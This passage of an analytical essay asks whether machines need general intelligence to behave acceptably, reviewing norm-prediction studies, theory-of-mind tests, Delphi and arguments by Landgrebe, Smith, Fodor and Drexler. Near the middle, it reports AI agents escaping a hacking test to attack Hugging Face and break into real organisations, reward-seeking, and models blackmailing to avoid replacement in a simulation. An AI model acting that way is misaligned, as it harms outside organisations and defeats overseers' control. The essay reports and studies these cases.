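The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave an evolutionary reason to connect social life with intelligence. *The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) begins with the puzzle that apes solve difficult problems in laboratories but seem to have little use for this ability in the wild. Humphrey had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where food was plentiful and predators were few. Chimpanzees do use tools to catch termites, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying each other.

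Humphrey argued that creative intelligence serves mainly to hold society together. A member of a group benefits from keeping the group intact but also from outwitting the others in it, so it has to foresee how they will react to what it does. Humphrey suggested that Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult when Man Friday arrived. Competition also raises the level of intelligence an animal needs, because its rivals belong to its own breeding community. If the cleverer ones have more offspring, the next generation has cleverer rivals to deal with, an effect Humphrey called a ratchet.

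The main objection is that finding food may have been just as important as social life. In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because they have to remember where and when fruit ripens. Brain size and group size are only rough measures of intelligence and social complexity, so the result doesn't refute Humphrey, but it does show that the comparative evidence is far from settled.

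Even if Humphrey is right about apes, his hypothesis explains how one family of animals became intelligent, which leaves open whether a machine could behave well by other means. He wrote that nobody could play the game of social plotting "merely on the basis of accumulated knowledge", any more than they could play chess that way. Chess now looks like a poor comparison, because Deep Blue beat the world champion without general intelligence.

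### Predicting what people find appropriate

Language models now predict everyday social norms very well, at least in the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a survey in which 555 Americans rated behaviours from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The survey combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or chewing gum, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus, to make 555 scenarios. Each participant rated 50 scenarios, and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked language models to estimate each scenario's average rating.

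GPT-4.5 was off from the averages by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 99.5% of them, GPT-5 better than 99.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 98.0%. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, but rounding the models' answers to match made little difference.

However, the models had to predict the average rating, while the people gave their own opinions. If half of a group rates a behaviour 4 and the other half rates it 8, the average is 6 and every person is 2 points away from it, even if they all know exactly what the group thinks. Strimling and colleagues reply that people were largely reporting a shared norm, not just their personal preferences. The follow-up *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* answers the objection better. In that study, 320 people estimated the averages for the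 same scenarios, and six models still clearly beat the average person.

The models' low average error also conceals some large mistakes. The table shows five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Reading in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
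| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 8.4 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "reading in church" to mean hymns and prayers, while most of the models treated it as reading a book of one's own. Mumbling generally seems rude, but in a cinema it is the politest way to talk. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging several models' estimates in the follow-up helped very little, whereas averaging people's estimates helped a great deal because their mistakes differed. If many assistants use similar models, their social mistakes won't cancel out as people's do.

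### Choosing what to do

Rating behaviour is easier than finding a tactful way out of a difficult situation. Employers test the second skill with situational judgement tests, which describe a problem at work and ask for the best and worst of several responses. For *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave five chatbots a test with 12 situations and four responses to each. The answer key, based on ratings by 109 experts, wasn't public. Scores could range from −24 to +24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten attempts, and the weakest chatbot, Gemini, averaged 13.9. A comparison group of 276 applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2. Such applicants usually do well on these tests.

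The chatbots performed unevenly. In one situation, 59% of the applicants found the best response, while all five chatbots missed it every time. Some chatbots also changed their answers between attempts, occasionally picking the same response as the best in one attempt and the worst in another.

Results for emotions are similar. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original studies.

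### Tests of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people know, want and believe. Ana uses it when she works out that Ben doesn't yet know about the taxi. In a classic test, someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn, and the test-taker must say what she thinks is inside. Models' training data may include many such stories, so researchers alter them. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she would expect chocolate, matching the familiar story and ignoring the change.

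Altered stories can also show that a model understands more than its score suggests. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, published in 2024, compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests, but it did badly at recognising a faux pas. In a typical story, a visitor calls her friend's curtains horrible without realising that the friend has just bought them. The test question is whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't say, whereas LLaMA2 correctly answered no and scored higher than people.

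The researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. LLaMA2's advantage was illusory, probably because it tended to answer that people didn't know things, whatever the story suggested. GPT-4 could make the right inference but was too cautious to commit to an answer. The original scores had therefore ranked the two models the wrong way round. The models are now old, but any test with only one version of each question can lead to the same mistake.

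### Delphi

In 2021, Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released Delphi, an attempt to build a machine specifically for moral judgement, with a paper called *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. They further trained an existing language model on about 1.7 million judgements by people, mostly Americans. Users typed in an action and Delphi replied with a short verdict, such as "it's rude". On new examples from the same collection, people agreed with about 92% of its verdicts. It could also handle some changes of context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as fine, and killing one to please your child as wrong.

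Once the public could use Delphi, people quickly found absurd verdicts. One was that genocide is acceptable if it makes everybody happy. According to the *New York Times*, the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, and the answer was yes. When he changed the number to 101, the answer was no. Weighing the lives could not produce both answers, so they must have depended partly on the wording.

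Delphi comes closest to being a narrow system for judging conduct. Its score shows that ordinary moral verdicts don't require general intelligence, but its failures show that the score guaranteed little about its answers to unusual questions. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but they are also much more general, so their improvement doesn't show that a narrow system could have improved in the same way.

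### Norms in other societies

These tests barely cover the world outside the West, so a machine could do well on all of them and still offend people in most countries. Strimling and colleagues used only American scenarios and participants, Western experts set the answers in Mittelstädt and colleagues' test, and Delphi was trained on mainly American judgements.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, measured the size of this problem using the survey of 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of each of the 150 scenarios in each society. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did, and often put the societies in the wrong order. The correlation between the estimated and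 real differences averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement and about 0 would be guesswork.

The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about the differences that shock them. Asking the models in the local language helped only a little. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, whether it was asked in English or Arabic. When the question named no country, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States.

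One weakness of the survey is that about 70% of the participants in a typical society were students, but asking GPT-5 about students in particular hardly improved its accuracy. The models also answered with little or no extended reasoning, and more reasoning might have improved their answers. All 90 societies probably appear somewhere in the training data, so the study can't show how a model would handle norms it had never read about. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar evidence from a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

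Even a correct national average would be a poor guide to any one person. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found that people within a country often disagree. A visitor to an unfamiliar country has the same difficulty as the models, but can watch what others do, notice a frown and apologise, which none of these tests allows a model to do.

### Judging the people who break norms

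Someone who behaves acceptably also has to know how to react when others don't. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, call expectations about such reactions metanorms. For instance, most people who see a stranger drop litter say nothing, and would think it odd to shout. The models they tested predicted more punishment and intervention than people did. Some overestimated onlookers' anger and disgust, and others overestimated their contempt for strangers and distant acquaintances. An assistant guided by these expectations could recognise every offence correctly and still react too harshly.

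People may also hold machines to a different standard. In the dictator game, one player splits a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that participants considered the same split most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the decision, but overall they rated the model's choices as less appropriate than a person's. So a machine that copied human manners perfectly might still not be fully acceptable.

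### Taking part

SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2023, has models take part in conversations rather than answer questions about them. Two characters meet in an invented situation, such as haggling over the price of a second-hand item, and each has a private goal. The scores cover whether they reach their goals, keep secrets, obey social rules and stay on good terms. In the hardest situations, GPT-4 reached its goals significantly less often than people did. That result is three years old, and developers have long since built better models. The method is also limited whichever model it tests, because the characters have nothing real to lose and no relationship that continues the next day.

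In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem", which arises when a robot predicts where each pedestrian might go and looks for a path that avoids them all. In a dense crowd the pedestrians' possible paths cover the whole floor, so the robot stops. People don't get stuck because they expect others to make room, and others do. Trautman and Krause therefore had the robot predict everyone's movements jointly, including how people would adjust to the robot.

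Trautman and colleagues later tested this method in 488 runs through real crowds. At densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre, the robot did about as well as people who steered it by remote control. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Making room is a small bargain of the kind Chater describes, and the robot needed only a statistical model of walking to take part in it, much as self-driving taxis merge with other traffic. Crossing a crowded room therefore doesn't require general intelligence, though the robot presumably wouldn't know to avoid walking between a photographer and a wedding party.

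The most serious failures of conduct in 2026 involved AI agents working on computers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of the test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

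### Ability, motivation and tests

These agents probably had the relevant knowledge, since models that can rate the politeness of mumbling in a cinema can presumably also identify breaking into another company's computers as wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored. That looks like a problem of motivation, meaning what training has led a system to pursue. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, and an agent may learn to pursue a high score even when that means breaking the rules.

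Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) offers more direct evidence. In a simulated company, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Some wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical, then did it anyway. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but didn't stop it. The situations were artificial, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, but ignorance of the norm can't explain the result.

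Missing ability explains other failures better. Getting Algeria wrong brought the models in the 90-society study no benefit. In some of Anthropic's break-ins, the model may also have mistaken a real company for part of an exercise. It could have learned the rule and still failed to recognise that it applied. Judgement tests hardly measure this skill, because they describe the situation and include the question of whether the behaviour is appropriate, whereas Ana, in the corridor, has to notice for herself that there is a question to answer.

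The tests are also weaker evidence about machines than about people. Situational judgement tests predict how people perform at work because people who recognise the tactful response are usually able and willing to give it. Nobody has established the same link for language models, and Mittelstädt and colleagues say that their results don't show that chatbots would behave well. A better test would give a model the same situation twice, once as a question and once within a task where the norm comes up without warning. A wrong answer to the question would indicate missing knowledge. If the model answered correctly but broke the norm during the task, its reasoning might show whether it had overlooked the norm or disregarded it.

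A machine that behaves badly because it isn't motivated to behave well may still be generally intelligent, since very intelligent people behave badly too. How much a machine must understand to behave acceptably depends mostly on what it is allowed to do. A robot that only crosses a cafeteria can break very few norms, and its designers can deal with those one at a time. An agent with access to a company's messages, money and customers can break nearly any norm that applies to an employee, so it needs to understand about as much as an employee does.

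## The argument that no computer can do these tasks

Chater thinks a truly social machine would need nearly the whole of human intelligence, but his view leaves open whether anyone could build one. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith say that nobody can. They agree that language, social behaviour and open-ended environments demand human-level intelligence, and conclude that computers will never master them. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) is the fullest statement of this position. Landgrebe and Smith do not object to narrow systems, and count translation and image recognition among AI's great successes.

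### The numbered argument

Landgrebe and Smith call a machine generally intelligent if it at least equals human intelligence, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Slightly shortened, their argument runs as follows:

1. A generally intelligent machine would need intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
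3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can emulate them, and a generally intelligent machine is impossible.

They compare the conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, and think it rules out even a machine as intelligent as a crow. They mean that such a machine is mathematically impossible, like a general method for telling whether any given computer program will ever stop, and not just out of reach of present technology, as fusion power is, so faster computers would make no difference.

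A proof shows that no program anyone could ever write can solve the stopping problem. Landgrebe and Smith survey the known ways of modelling complex systems, argue that each one fails, and add that a successful method would take a discovery even more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will find such a method, but unlike the proof about the stopping problem, it doesn't show that none can exist.

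Landgrebe and Smith (2026) word their argument more cautiously in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They say that the behaviour of a complex system may well be computable once somebody knows the equations and the starting conditions, but that nobody can obtain these, which they call "in-practice unobtainability". They still hold that no machine will ever be generally intelligent, but their argument now depends on what engineers can find out, so engineering results can count against it.

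### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. Simon (2023) lists the seven features they use to define a complex system in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*.

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolution | The system's boundaries shift, and its elements and their interactions change |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of element play different roles, and an element's role can change |
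| Force overlay | All four basic physical forces typically act together |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the system's possible states don't predict the path it will take |
| Drivenness | A reliable supply of energy keeps the system from settling down |
| Context dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start can lead to large ones later |

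The weather, a living cell and a stock market are all complex in this sense. The formal core of the argument is non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who keeps going wins about half the rounds, so over time that player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 131 times the starting sum, while the typical player has about 0.5% of that sum left.

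Machine learning reduces a system's errors on past examples, and the theory that justifies this assumes that future examples will come from the same source. If the patterns of human life keep changing, a low error on past examples does not guarantee a low error on future ones.

Non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish this conclusion, because a line of arithmetic was enough to predict what happens to the typical gambler. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is far simpler than a real complex system. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that people constantly produce situations unlike any before. Even if that is true, learning from the past can work without a guarantee, as it does for people. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to such situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. They also hold that the brain obeys the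 laws of physics, so some physical process must produce this ability, and they need to explain why no computer could do something similar.

### Why conversation and company should defeat a machine

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith regard mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. In their 2019 paper, they call it sufficient because the ability to converse freely about anything would be strong evidence that a machine had general intelligence. They call it necessary because language is the main way people express their intellect, and because many of the jobs people would want a generally intelligent machine to do depend on it. For example, a robot that moves goods has to understand a shouted warning, a program that handles insurance claims has to understand letters, and a telephone agent has to hold a conversation.

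The case that these abilities are sufficient for general intelligence is evidential, in the sense used at the start, and fairly strong. The case that they are necessary is weaker. The jobs show what customers would want, not what intelligence consists of. An intellect can also survive the loss of its main means of expression. People with global aphasia, for example, can still reason, although they grew up with language.

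Landgrebe and Smith then give three reasons why no machine could learn to converse. No known type of mathematical model fits human dialogue. People can talk about anything they have lived through or imagined, so no collection of examples could be large enough. The examples also record only what people said, not how they understood it.

They illustrate the problem with a conversation between Mary and Jack. In the seventh round, Mary says something that Jack can understand only by recalling the third. It also reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, and his answer draws on that experience, so it makes sense to him but surprises her. Many standard models of sequences assume that the next step depends only on the present state, which is not true of this conversation.

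However, a language model doesn't rely only on the last remark. It can use the third round of the conversation as easily as the sixth, as long as the text still fits into its input. It can't access Jack's private memory, but neither can Mary, and she can carry on talking to him.

Silences are a better example. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024), which accepts the impossibility argument, repeats the book's point that how long a pause should last depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, how tense the conversation is, the other person's social standing, and whether he has just looked at his phone. Landgrebe and Smith add that a pause may be an invitation to speak, the end of the conversation or a battle of wills, and that people tell these apart from a lifetime of experience and from what they want from the conversation. A transcript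 leaves out most of the relevant evidence.

Landgrebe and Smith make much the same case against social machines. They describe human societies as complex systems made up of complex systems, and argue that nobody could collect a representative sample of moral behaviour to train a machine on. To show how much conduct depends on its setting, they cite a record of about 450 pages covering a single day, 26 April 1949, in the life of Raymond, a seven-year-old in a small Kansas town. It ties everything he did to a particular environment. A machine with a human mental life would have to deal with all such settings, including ones that don't exist yet.

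### Coping with storms and copying brains

Simon finds two arguments in the book and thinks that both fail. One is that people cope with the complex systems around them, and that a machine could do so only with an accurate model of those systems. Simon asks in what sense people cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. Our best tools for dealing with a hurricane are imperfect computer models. If rough approximations are good enough for coping, a machine can use them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either. Either way, a machine doesn't need a better model of the world than people have.

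This reply works best for weather and markets, which people predict badly. People do much better in conversation, so a machine's approximations would have to be much better there too. But the same choice arises. Mary predicts Jack imperfectly, and a machine that predicted him no worse than she does would be as good a conversation partner.

The other argument, the numbered one, concerns copying the brain. Simon distinguishes between copying one particular system and producing another of the same type. Nobody can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who wanted to live on as a computer program might need an exact copy of their brain, but a builder of intelligent machines needs only something with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a person. Simon adds that the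 brain may not have all seven features, since researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is.

Landgrebe and Smith could still claim that a machine must at least be complex itself. Simon sees no clear reason why a computer couldn't be. In the Game of Life, a program in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules, complicated patterns grow and interact. Neural networks also show several features of complex systems, especially during training, when their adjustable values keep changing.

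Another, more abstract objection to the book is that if the brain is a physical system, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, then a computer can in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the second premise is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require specifying the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. They give a similar answer to a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

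These are good answers to anyone who thinks that possibility in principle settles the matter. Their last reply is weaker. They say that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, and so would not predict an open environment. But a person's life also follows only one path, and a simulation that could talk, learn and plan as that person does would be generally intelligent without predicting the world any better than the person does.

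### Language models as a test

The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics. It also adds material on practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness. Landgrebe and Smith claim that no training data could ever capture this intelligence. That can't be true of every practical skill, since self-driving cars have learned partly from recordings of driving.

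In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) treat large language models as partial models of a complex system. They compare a partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures some of the weather but isn't weather. On their account, people's intentions leave only traces in a written text, in the way its symbols are arranged. A language model captures that arrangement, or syntax, but not the meaning or purpose. It writes convincingly when a request resembles its training data and invents things when the request doesn't. In one of their examples, a model invents whole valleys in Switzerland.

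Some of Landgrebe and Smith's earlier claims were specific enough to test, and later evidence has gone against them. In 2019 they argued that a machine would usually lack the context to work out what "them" refers to in a sentence such as "They caught a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died." Within about a year, language models were getting nearly nine in ten Winograd schemas right, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. Landgrebe and Smith also thought that learning from rewards could not produce convincing conversation, because a program has no meaningful way to score a remark. OpenAI later trained one model to predict people's ratings and used its scores to train another. Landgrebe and Smith also expected most people to notice quickly that they were talking to a machine, but in typed conversations of up to fifteen minutes, judges have picked the machine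 as the human more often than not.

These results undermine the argument from variety. People can say endlessly many things, but a model evidently learned enough from a finite sample to reply sensibly to most of what strangers said to it. An anonymous reviewer on Astral Codex Ten raised a similar objection in 2023, noting that language models had already mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning.

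Landgrebe and Smith can still say that nobody has run the test they asked for in 2019. It requires a spoken conversation of any length in which the machine sees the other person, reads gestures and facial expressions, and does more than answer questions. The person must never have to make a special effort because they are talking to a machine. Typed Turing tests lasting a few minutes fall well short of this. The requirement is fair because they stated it before any machine came close to meeting it.

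They can also question the scores. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software on which the best models scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct repairs. Some models could also reproduce the official solutions from memory. When a harder successor, built partly from private code, appeared in 2025, leading models scored only about 23% on it. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the harder tasks explain some of the drop, and that a bad test doesn't show that models lack the ability.

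Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with fresh, hidden and constantly renewed material will show that machines can't handle sequences absent from their training. Two results count against this. The 2025 translation contest used mostly recent documents, and GPT-6 Astra learned hidden games without being told the rules. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that they already regard translation as narrow, and that a game with fixed rules is a logic system, as they said of Go. Both answers are consistent with their book. But if they classify every new success as partial or narrow, no result short of complete general intelligence could count against them. The conversation they described in 2019 avoids this problem because they said in advance what a machine would have to do.

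### A theorem about learning from data

Computer scientists and cognitive scientists have made another argument, which doesn't depend on complex systems. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that a machine with human-like intelligence is possible in principle. But they claim to prove that creating one by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required would grow far too quickly as the problem got larger. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

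Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the problem she has to solve. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and a behaviour. She must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation drawn from D, *n* is its size, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the subset suitable in *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat that chance. The margin may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If two of ten behaviours are suitable, random choice succeeds 20% of the time. With a margin of 1/*n* and *n* = 100, the program has to succeed only 21% of the time.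 Dr Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail to find such a program on most attempts.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists have shown to be intractable. A solver receives example strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must say which is true. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method that worked on any data. The solver could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method, and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist. If repeated attempts never produced one that did, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly. If, as is usually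 assumed, the hardest problems of this kind have no fast solution, no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy objects to the words "any data". In the informal account, D describes how people behave, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. Some of these distributions are unlearnable by design, such as those whose labels come from a cryptographic function built to hide any pattern. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that, and much of it has obvious structure. For example, the moves of human chess players obey the rules of chess.

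He supports the objection by applying the same proof to other tasks. Replacing "human-like intelligence" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged, yet neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. It establishes only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. A method that learns human behaviour doesn't also have to learn coded messages.

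Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the theorem is compatible with AI's apparent successes. That is correct, because success at any one size of situation can't refute a claim about how the work grows with size. They also say that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make the result a lower bound, so real engineers face an even harder task. Guerzhoy replies that these conditions make her task easier in some ways, but that van Rooij and colleagues haven't ruled out that they make it harder in others. Learning from arbitrary data may be harder than learning from human behaviour, so the bound doesn't follow.

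A repaired proof would need to describe human behaviour in precise mathematical terms and show that it is hard to learn. One could argue that it is hard to learn because people can carry out complicated algorithms, whose results are hard to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do so with pen and paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include their intermediate steps. The proof would also have to cover learning methods suited to human behaviour. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a structure well suited to natural images, and nobody has ruled out an equally suitable structure for human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a structure exists, or that human behaviour can be learned efficiently, only that the theorem doesn't rule out either.

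## Specialised and general systems on the same task

Landgrebe and Smith deny that any machine can be generally intelligent, but they accept that narrow systems work. If engineers joined enough narrow systems together, the collection might do everything a competent person can, even though each part could do only one job. Descartes thought nobody could make enough parts, but he was imagining parts a craftsman would have to build one at a time.

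### The mind as a set of tools

Evolution may have built the human mind as a collection of specialised circuits, or modules. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) argue that natural selection shaped each one to solve a problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors met repeatedly, such as avoiding spoiled food, choosing a mate or working out what other people want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* repeats Steven Pinker's comparison of the mind to a Swiss Army knife.

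Cosmides and Tooby base part of their argument on an engineering principle, that a tool that does one job well rarely does another well. The heart pumps blood and the liver removes poisons, and neither could do the other's job. Similarly, the circuits a woman uses to choose food might serve her badly in choosing a husband, because the two choices depend on different qualities.

Cosmides and Tooby also argue that general rules of reasoning contain too little information. "If P then Q; P; therefore Q" is valid whatever P and Q are about, so it gives no guidance on any particular subject. A child with only such rules would have far too many possible explanations for whatever it saw. They think infants come with "crib sheets" instead. Babies less than ten minutes old turn towards patterns that look like faces, and infants of two and a half months are surprised when one solid object seems to pass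 through another.

The second argument works against a reasoner that has no knowledge, but not against a general learner that can acquire the knowledge it needs. A language model starts training with no facts and learns them on thousands of subjects through a single procedure.

The theory also covers only problems that recurred for our ancestors, which excludes learning calculus and driving a car. Cosmides and Tooby call such skills by-products, much as skateboarding is a by-product of the sense of balance that evolved for walking. But general intelligence includes the ability to handle new tasks, so a theory of it has to explain these by-products. Someone learning calculus has to combine abilities that evolved for other purposes, and the list of modules doesn't explain how.

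### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted modules for perception and language but not for thought in general. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that a module works partly by ignoring most of what a person knows. In one familiar optical illusion, two lines still look unequal after you measure them and find them equal, because your visual system doesn't use the measurement. But when people decide what to believe, anything they know may be relevant.

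If the bread at a bakery stops rising, the cause could be old yeast, a power cut that cooled the room overnight, a new water filter, or an employee with a grudge who left out the sugar. To find the cause, the baker needs to know some chemistry, remember last night's weather and have some idea of who is angry with whom. A baking module that could use all this would have access to nearly everything the baker knows, so it would not be a module in Fodor's sense. Fodor added that people prefer explanations that fit well with the rest of their beliefs, and that no module can judge this fit using only information about its own subject.

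Cosmides and Tooby accept that some circuits must combine the output of the others. For the bakery, though, combining is most of the work.

Another difficulty is how a problem gets to the right module, which Fodor discussed in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Cosmides and Tooby believe that people have a module for detecting cheats, who take a benefit without giving what they owe in return. Before this module can start, something has to recognise that the situation is an exchange of favours. If a general ability does this, the mind isn't made only of modules. If another module does it, something must select the situations for that module too.

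The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett suggested in 2005 that modules might work like enzymes, which float among many kinds of molecule and react only with those that fit. Nothing would then have to assign work to each module. This is plausible for faces, which have a recognisable shape, but less so for the bakery, where flat bread looks much the same whether the yeast or the employee is to blame.

### Drexler's services

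Engineers could try to build such a collection on purpose. Drexler (2019) proposes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could come to do every task people can through a growing set of separate services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. Some services would coordinate others, and no single generally intelligent agent would be necessary. He points out that a modern company already works this way, since it employs chemists, accountants and engineers, none of whom could do all the others' jobs.

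One weakness of the comparison with a company is that every employee is generally intelligent. A chemist can read an email from an accountant, notice that the request makes no sense and ask what it meant. Companies therefore show that specialists achieve more together than alone, but not that they could still work together if each could do nothing outside their speciality.

Drexler offers a way to match tasks to services. A neural network can represent each task and each service as a list of numbers, with all the lists the same length. Training would place tasks close to the services that can do them. To handle a new request, the system finds the nearest service, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

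If two numbers represent each service and request, a translation service might be at (1, 0) and a bookkeeping service at (0, 1). A request to "translate this Finnish invoice" at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 to translation and 0.6 to bookkeeping, so it goes to translation. The question "has our Finnish supplier charged us twice?" might be at (0.6, 0.8), so it goes to bookkeeping, which can't process Finnish. Some other service has to identify the two parts of the job and put them in order. For unfamiliar jobs, this is the hard step Fodor had in mind.

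There will also be tasks that are far from what any existing service can do. For these, Drexler includes services that develop new services. They would respond more slowly at first and need a fuller description of the task. In his slides for a 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence".

A collection of services that can build whatever a new task calls for is generally intelligent as a whole, even if each service is narrow. Drexler is therefore not claiming that machines could do everything without general intelligence. Without the services that develop new ones, the collection would fail at any task its builders had left out.

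He also cites a 2017 translation network that contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them a subject. Many current language models have the same design. A machine can therefore have specialised parts and still learn everything through one training process.

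### The Mathematical Olympiad

Specialised and general systems have both attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems, each worth seven points.

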